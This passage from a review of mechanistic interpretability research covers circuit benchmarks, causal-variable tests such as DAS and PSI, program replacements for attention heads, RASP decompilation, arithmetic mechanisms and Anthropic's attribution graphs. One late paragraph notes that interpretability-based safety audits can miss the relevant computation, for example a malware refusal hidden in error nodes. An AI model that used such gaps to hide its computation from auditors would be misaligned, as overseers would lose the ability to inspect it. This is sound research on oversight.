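which is 0 if circuits of every size reproduce the full model. The other score rewards components that help the model give the right answer. Using two scores avoids the problem that a circuit can look complete because it omits the components that lower the score.

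The method that did best overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of patching the connections one by one. On Llama-3.1 8B, its circuits had a CMD of 0.01 for sentences like the one about John and Mary, 0.00 for arithmetic, 0.11 for easy school science questions and 0.22 for harder ones. Random circuits scored about 0.74 on all of these. Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always help. The exact method gave a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

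The causal variable track tests whether particular activations carry a given variable of a symbolic model. For multiple-choice questions, the symbolic model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its label. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example of how swapping activations can separate these steps. The base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the right answer is the second, C. The source question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is the fourth, D. If the activations swapped in from the source question carry the position, the language model should answer A, the label of the base question's fourth option. If they carry the label itself, it should answer D.

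The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last two rows come from Muratore and Mathis, who added a random-subspace baseline and their own method, PSI.

| Method | Science questions: label | Science questions: position | Colour questions: position | Two-digit addition: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
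| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation vector | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | 17 (28) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| PSI | 97 (100) | 80 (92) | 80 (91) | 52 (64) |

The 100% scores for the label are not very impressive, because swapping the entire activation vector also reaches 100% in the best layer. In a late layer, that vector already contains the finished answer. Position is a harder test because the method has to transfer it without transferring the label, and DAS does clearly better on this test than swapping the entire vector.

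Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, although researchers had designed the features to be more interpretable. Comparing the features with DAS is less fair, because DAS fits its directions to the variable being tested, while the autoencoders were trained without information about which variables the benchmark would test. The comparison with neurons is fairer, because the neurons weren't fitted to those variables either, and a learned mask selected neurons and features in the same way.

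No method did well on addition. The symbolic model carries a one, as schoolchildren do. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should produce 32. The answer should stay the same in about a quarter of swaps, so a swap with no effect would match the prediction that often. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma-2 as no better than chance and those for Llama-3.1 as faint signs of success. Muratore and Mathis note that these scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper. The models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a linear method can't isolate.

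A mistake in the symbolic model would also lower the score. Both the benchmark paper and Geiger's slides define the carry as 1 if the last digits add up to more than 10. Read literally, this rule gives no carry when the digits add up to exactly 10, as 9 of the 100 possible pairs do. If the experiments used the rule as written, a network that carried correctly would fail some of the swaps.

The variable track also leaves out every prompt that the model answers wrongly, so its scores only measure how well the descriptions fit correct answers. Someone diagnosing errors can't assume that the descriptions fit the wrong answers equally well.

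*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on these results. Combining several methods helped with circuits, and non-linear maps were substantially better at locating causal variables. Muratore and Mathis still use only linear maps because passing the test with a more flexible map proves less, and an unrestricted map makes the test trivial.

### Testing a variable without a complete algorithm

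DAS normally needs an executable symbolic model to supply the target answer for each swap. Muratore and Mathis observe that the accuracy measure depends only on this answer, not on how the symbolic model arrived at it. Their method, PSI (Programmable Semantic Interventions), therefore requires only a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change them. For the position variable, the list is the question's option labels in order, and the rule is that the base takes on the source's position. PSI reads the target from the language model's own probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to supply the correct answers.

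PSI scores higher than DAS in three of the four columns above, but it had more training data and more training steps. When both were matched, the two methods performed about equally well. PSI did worse than DAS on a task where the model had to recall a city's country, continent or language. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to the model spreading its probability thinly over many possible answers. Most of their benchmark scores come from single training runs.

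The method is particularly useful when the model is wrong, because a description of how a task should be done can be a poor guide to what the model computed. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on Gemma-2's own answers to science questions and another on the correct answers. They then tested swaps from 111 source questions that Gemma-2 had answered wrongly. The first subspace transferred the model's wrong answer 85.9% of the time, and the second did so 72.1% of the time.

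They also found that a variable can pass the test in one format and account for less of the behaviour in another. They trained a subspace on questions with lettered options and tested it, without retraining, on questions with numbered options. A numbered source question still changed the answer to a lettered base question more than 92% of the time. In the other direction, with a numbered base question, the answer followed the source less than half the time, although Gemma-2 answered 95% of numbered questions correctly. The subspace seems to represent position in both formats, but with numbered options the model does not rely on it alone.

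### Where the description comes from

All of these methods begin with a hypothesis, which an intervention then tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", in which the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for its variables. A program can propose the hypothesis instead of a person, as when Hayes and colleagues had a language model write Python functions to replace attention heads. Even with PSI, the researcher must decide to look for position as a variable and list its possible answers. For the carry in addition, the researcher has to solve the task to write this list, because it requires working out the sums both with and without the carry.

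The hypothesis also limits how much a high score can explain. In the benchmark's model of multiple-choice questions, a lookup table gives the position of the right option. The description covers the step from position to label but not how the language model determines which option is right, which is most of what someone would want explained about a science question.

A researcher can compare only the candidate descriptions that someone has thought of. If Wu and colleagues had tested only the midpoint and range accounts of Alpaca, their best score would have been 0.72, well above its baseline of about 0.60. They might have taken the account with that score for an imperfect version of the right one, and the score would not have pointed them to the separate comparisons with each limit.

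## Can readable programs replace parts of a language model?

A language model can generate far more candidate descriptions than a person can, and if it writes them as programs, researchers can test each one by running it. Programs are also more precise than sentences. "This head attends to the previous noun" doesn't specify what the head does when there is no previous noun, or how it divides its attention between two. A Python function has to return a number for every pair of tokens, so it covers those cases too. Researchers can compare its numbers with the head's, or run the model with the program in the head's place.

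### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues produced a program for every head in four models: GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions. They worked in four steps:

1. Run the model on short, simple stories and record each head's attention matrices.
2. Give Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the head's strongest attention weights, and ask for a Python function that predicts the whole matrix from the text alone.
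3. Show it the stories on which the function did best and worst, and let it revise the function once.
4. Keep whichever version does better on stories it has not seen.

The functions could call standard tools for analysing grammar, so a program might look up the phrase a word belongs to. All 1,664 programs together cost about $150.

The score is the overlap between the head's matrix $A$ and the program's matrix $\hat{A}$:

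$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head divides its attention 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three tokens, and the program puts all of it on the first. The overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 54%, although the program has 70% of the attention in the right place. In general, because each row of both matrices sums to 1, an overlap of $s$ means a share of $2s/(1+s)$ is in the right place.

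The best program for each head had a mean overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, well above the means for random and uniform attention. By the formula, an overlap of 69% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place. The programs fitted BERT much less well. The paper's appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), so the figures above are approximate.

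"Best" here means the best in the whole library, and Claude had usually written that program for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama. The program written for a given TinyLlama head had a mean overlap with it of only 28%. Claude was therefore poor at working out what a particular head does from its attention, and the high scores come from choosing among many programs. A program written for one head can still describe another well, since several heads may do nearly the same thing.

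Many of the best programs are very simple. In GPT-2's early layers, most of them just attend to the first token. Researchers call a head that does this an attention sink. Such a head often contributes little to the output, so a high overlap can mean that there was not much to explain.

### Running the model with programs in place of heads

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with their best programs, starting with the highest overlap. They replaced only the attention matrix of each head, so a program accounts for which tokens the head attends to, but not for what it copies from them.

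They measured the damage by perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average at best, which would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. This was on the same kind of stories that Claude had worked from.

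The first control gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced. This shows that programs are not interchangeable, but the control is easy to beat because a wrong program gives later layers information from the wrong places. The second control, which set each head's contribution to zero, is harder to beat. The programs beat it in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, they did only about as well as zeroing until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to attention sinks. The result at 25% is therefore almost no evidence of whether that model's programs are right.

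The same problem affects the paper's tests on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Models kept their accuracy when programs replaced 30–40% of heads, but deleting the heads preserved accuracy about as well in GPT-2 until roughly half were gone, and in TinyLlama until about a third were. The paper nevertheless takes its result to mean that programs capture the replaced heads' function almost completely. The best evidence for the programs comes from Llama-3B.

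### A circuit that a solver can check

An overlap of 79% leaves plenty of room for error. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, demands exact agreement on a much narrower task: choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a quotation. The method uses a solver, software that either finds an input on which a claim fails or proves that none exists. If $D$ is a fixed set of prompts, $d(C,x)$ is the mark that circuit $C$ prefers on prompt $x$, and $P(x)$ is the right mark according to a short program, the claim is

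$$\forall x \in D:\quad d(C,x) = P(x)$$

The claim holds for all 1,280 prompts in $D$. The circuit's three connections run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the output. Removing any one of them changes the answer on 640 prompts.

Anyone could check 1,280 answers by running the circuit 1,280 times, as Somani acknowledges, but the method also gives guarantees that no list of test runs can. For example, let $m$ be the margin by which the circuit prefers the right mark, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the vectors that turn its final activations into scores for the two marks. If a disturbance changes each final activation by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin shrinks by at most $\varepsilon\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1$. The answer is therefore safe from every such disturbance if

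$$m > \varepsilon\,\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert_1$$

All the prompts meet this condition at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the most fragile one would tolerate about 0.015.

These guarantees apply to a modified model. Somani started with a GPT-2-sized model trained with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation layers, replaced the learned attention in two heads with programs, and retrained the parts of those heads that write to the rest of the network. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary to the circuit. The changes to the heads raised the model's perplexity from 24.7 to 25.6. Somani does not claim that the original model works this way or that the circuit is right on prompts outside the set, and the solver found a counterexample there.

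Somani's failed attempts may matter more to other researchers than the proof. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, retraining after inserting the programs restored the right answers, but the model had learned to produce them without the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the model depend on the programs, another attention head took over the computation. The model kept using the programs only in a third version, which replaced that head with a program too.

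At GPT-2 scale, the model could already bypass both heads before any retraining. With them removed, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. Somani therefore froze everything outside the program heads so that training could not create a new bypass, but the existing one remained. Removing both program heads from the finished model still leaves 1,256 correct answers. The program determines every answer within the isolated circuit, but the full model depends on the program heads for only 24 prompts.

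Good performance after a replacement is therefore weak evidence that the program contributes to that performance. Researchers also have to remove the program and see whether performance falls, which is why the comparison with deletion is important in the experiments on attention heads.

### Extracting programs from small transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) derives a program from a trained model's weights, rather than writing one and installing it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions, another gathers information from them, and a third transforms each position separately.

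The method first translates the whole transformer into an equivalent program, which is exact if linear operations can replace the normalisation layers. Since the program needs a variable for every path information can take through the layers, its length grows exponentially with the model's size. The researchers then use interventions to find and delete the parts that don't affect the output, and replace the remaining matrices, where they can, with simple operations such as "same token" or "previous position". They count the result as faithful if all its predictions match the model's on at least 90% of inputs.

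A four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string was converted into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. The short program calculates each character's share of the string and outputs the character with the largest share. For "abbcb", the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so it outputs b. The method also recovered the induction-head arrangement that researchers had found by hand, this time from a model that copies strings without repeated tokens.

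Extraction depended on whether the model had learned a general solution. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Models handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The researchers could extract programs for all eight tasks and 9 of the languages. Extraction failed on every model that could not handle the longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that those models contain no short program.

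That may be right, but extraction can also fail because of the method's limits. The method worked on models of balanced brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed at a depth of 3, because it could not make that model's normalisation layers linear. It would be odd if only the depth-3 model lacked a short program.

Each of these models learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data is so varied, but it might contain short sub-programs for particular tasks.

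### Models trained to be readable

Some researchers constrain a model during training so that they can read it afterwards. In Transformer Programs, a 2023 design by Friedman and colleagues, the residual stream consists of separate named variables, and the MLPs work as lookup tables. The model starts with a soft mixture of the options for each choice, and training gradually narrows each mixture to a single option. After training, researchers can write the model out as Python.

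*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows why reading the code is worthwhile. One program's task was to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. The program got every sequence in its test sample right, but given seven 4s, it returned sixes. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example needed one. A random test would rarely catch this error, since seven values drawn from six symbols are all the same once in 46,656 times. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

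In their other, less encouraging case study, the program was meant to list values from most to least frequent. It was more than 2,000 lines long, and for 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a single step. Before this step, "3" led "4" by 15.9 to 15.8. The step counted the 4s correctly, but the program's weights turned this count into a penalty of 8.6 for "3" and only 1.4 for "4". A larger model trained on revised data answered 4, 1, 1. The researchers could explain particular errors but never recovered the full ranking algorithm. A person can read every line of such a program and still be unable to reason about the whole, so writing an explanation as code does not guarantee that it meets the symbolic standard.

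The constraints also reduce accuracy. For addition, one partly trained model got 90.5% of complete answers right while it still used soft mixtures, but the Python extracted from it got 14.2% right. Solvers also quickly become too slow as inputs get longer. Checking one program on inputs of length seven took about 100 minutes, and at length eight the solver had not finished after eight hours.

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues for making only part of a model readable. In what Yang calls "generative interpretability", a model produces several intermediate values with plain meanings, which people can inspect and change before the output appears. For example, a customer-service system might calculate a refund as an explicit amount, so that the company can correct it before the customer sees a reply. Yang argues against going further because networks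 represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and a model in which every direction had one clean meaning would lose most of that capacity.

Yang's position paper has no experiments, and Yang admits that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a language model's knowledge, or a general way to join the symbolic and neural parts. Somani's results also suggest that correcting the readable refund amount might have little effect if later layers still have access to the customer's message, because they may recompute the amount from it. Yang's definition requires later computation to depend on the readable value, but that value would also have to be the only source of the information.

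### Does a short description always exist?

Most of these successes concern single heads, tiny models or tasks with a known algorithm, and most of what a large model does may have no short symbolic description. Somani's search for circuits that already existed in the GPT-2-sized model partly supports this objection. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. Choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket requires the same algorithm with different symbols, but the only bracket circuit that passed its test had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads. Smaller bracket circuits were right on 247 and 255 of 256 prompts, so a short description may be nearly right even when nobody can find one that is exactly right.

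Arithmetic is a good test of the objection, because people know compact algorithms for it and can check whether a model uses one. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters do use one. They found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^\top \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

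The matrix $C$ turns nine quantities, $a$ itself and a cosine and sine for each period $T$, into an activation vector. With a single period, the numbers would lie along a helix when plotted. Each period works like a clock face. On the face with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Adding these angles gives 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. The number at 72° is 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

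To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and patched in either the real activation for a number from another sum or an approximation to it. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the other sum's answer at the best layer. Principal components are a standard summary of the activations that assumes no particular shape. Both the principal components and the polynomial had as many dimensions as the helix.

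| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix preserves most of the effect in addition and subtraction, and a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order has no causal effect. On the last three tasks, the unscrambled helix does worse than principal components, so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

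In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix that represents their sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs build this helix using identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate this calculation, which is the crucial step. They also acknowledge that this algorithm may be one of several that the models combine.

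Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. Many loose rules can together pick out one answer. For example, if one hypothetical neuron favoured results ending in 8 and another favoured results between 140 and 165, only 158 would have its score raised by all three neurons.

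About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, are enough for most of Llama3-8B's correct arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic, then disabled one heuristic at a time and tested the model on sums it had previously got right. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the sums to which the disabled heuristic applied, and by less on the others. The researchers based the types on patterns they could recognise by eye, and they warn that such categories may reflect human habits of thought more than the model's own abstractions.

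The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons vary periodically with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, with the same periods as the helix. A neuron that peaks whenever $a+b$ ends in 8 fits this pattern and would also count as a heuristic for results ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features, but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The two accounts still disagree on whether the neurons together carry out one procedure. Evidence for the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate would settle this.

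Both accounts describe the kind of computation briefly, but their full descriptions are long. The clock algorithm can be stated in four steps, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron-level version fits a separate curve to each of 4,587 neurons and achieves about 75% of the performance of the real values. The heuristics fall into a few types but involve 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B.

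The clock algorithm also doesn't account for GPT-J's mistakes, since perfect execution would get every sum right and GPT-J gets 19.5% of them wrong. Predicting its mistakes would require the individual neurons' contributions, and even those may not be enough. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers from Llama3-8B with 50 wrong ones, more heuristics applied in the wrong cases, and the total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower in those cases.

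## Do labelled circuit diagrams of large models meet both standards?

Researchers at Anthropic keep accounts like these short enough to read by explaining the model's response to one prompt at a time and replacing the neurons with features that are easier to label. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on that prompt and their estimated influences on one another and on the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

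### How researchers make an attribution graph

The first step is to train a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a set of activations, whereas a transcoder learns to do an MLP's job: it reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features at a time. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

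$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises inaccurate predictions and large numbers of active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

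The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, this substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.) For each prompt they studied, they therefore built a corrected substitute. They added back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as "error nodes", and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

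With those parts fixed, the direct influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a simple product, $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The influences on a feature add up to its value before the threshold. To find out which features matter most for the answer, the researchers ignore the signs of the influences and rescale them so that each feature's inputs sum to 1. They then add up all the paths, direct and indirect:

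$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" gets 70% of its input from "Dallas", and that the answer "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas" and 10% directly from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52.

Pruning removes the features and connections with little influence. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher labels the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, the words they promote and the features they connect to, and groups features with similar roles. The researcher then suppresses or activates these groups in the original model and checks whether the effects match the diagram.

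### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it both works out the state first and draws on a memorised similar sentence. In the two-step route, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut that skips the state operates alongside this route.

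The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching set of features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Memorising a sentence about Dallas would not explain that answer. Replacing the Texas features with those for other places also worked, but they had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

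This is close to an interchange intervention on a symbolic model with one intermediate variable, the state, but the researchers chose the features by their labels and adjusted the strength by hand. The diagram shows that the Texas features promote "Austin", but it has no general rule for finding a capital, and the Oakland prompt needed a separate diagram.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

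Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths for computing 36 + 59. One handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Another path handles the approximate size and leads to features for a sum near 92. A third has intermediate precision. Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

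The lookup step follows from how features work. A feature adds up evidence from its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Let $u(a)$ be the evidence from the first number and $v(b)$ the evidence from the second. For any such feature,

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the total for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must also exceed the threshold. The feature would then be active for a sum other than 5, so it can't stand for "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step.

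When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The diagram correctly predicts which path will break, but not which wrong digit will appear. Adding 9 to itself would explain the final 8, but suppressing the feature for 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected if the model were adding 6 to itself. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

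Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95, and it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer there too and found the same features. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating descriptions in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

The traced method and the stated school method would both give 98, since 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1. Better evidence for the traced method is that the features for a sum near 92 survived. In the school method, the tens depend on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should have disturbed the size estimate too. This finding also fits the weak results of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's search for a carry variable, although that search used other models.

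The traced account bears on the dispute over whether models add with a clock-like algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues side mostly with the heuristics, because almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. They also say that the heuristics build on one another in a definite order. They regard the clock account as complementary, but some of the features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, can't be described in terms of periods.

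The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is the sum of the volume number and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This supports the label more strongly than another test on sums would, because the label was based on sums and the replacement still had the expected effect in a citation.

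### What the interventions test

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so its claims about Claude are hypotheses until someone tests them on Claude. Some of those tests are almost certain to succeed, because Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed during interventions, which makes the direct connection between two features nearly the same calculation in the graph and in the experiment. If the graph shows A promoting B, B promoting C and C promoting a word, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The effects on C and the word are the informative results. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

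Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This agreement is good, but some of it may be automatic for the reason above. The researchers also disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way and compared the changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of influence are less reliable than short ones.

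The researchers also had some freedom in setting up the interventions. Setting a group of features to zero often had too little effect, so they set the features to negative multiples of their normal values, although transcoder features are never negative on their own. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These choices make a visible effect more likely, but they don't determine which word the model will switch to.

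Other parts of the computation are missing from the graph, so no intervention on its features can test them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should answer "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this answer, but not why the model attended to that word, which the older account of induction heads does explain. The method also fails on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, because the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct.

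Error nodes can hide just as much of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off its features for declining to answer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit with these methods could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

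### How much of the diagram a person can read

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement, so another team might get a different share.

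A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers have built a classifier of reasoning errors on such graphs, but a person needs something smaller, and a smaller graph explains less. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while lighter pruning left 236 nodes and scored 0.87. (The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.)

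The published diagrams are simplified further. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour they explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as those for "this is a maths problem". Interventions on the diagrams' groups of features support the main connections but can't establish that nothing important is missing.

The labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. Working from ordinary text examples, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the lookup feature for 6 and 9 for a feature meaning "the sum ends in 5". They expect worse mistakes with subjects such as refusal, which have no complete list of cases to check.

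Features may also be narrower than their labels. A feature for saying "during" should be active whenever the model is about to say that word. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand, since no automatic method they tried was good enough. The groups make the diagram readable, but forming each one means deciding which differences to ignore.

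Attribution graphs also lack the generality of a rule, because each one covers a single prompt. The transcoder's connections are the same for every prompt, but many of the strongest ones link features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit sums removed most of these ineffective connections, and the rest formed a general, mostly readable circuit for addition. Outside such narrow areas, Ameisen and colleagues found the transcoder's connections hard to understand.

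### Words that a model has not written

Newer research from Anthropic takes its labels from what a representation does to the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, assign each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations at every layer. They calculate how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions:

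$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that produces the model's logits, gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. This readout is called the Jacobian lens. VocabProj, which labels a feature from the tokens it promotes, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and does worse in early layers. The Jacobian lens works in earlier layers than VocabProj, but its output is still mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

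For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether it matters, the researchers swap it for another word. If the columns of $V$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", $c = V^{\dagger}h$ gives the amount of each in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, then

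$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

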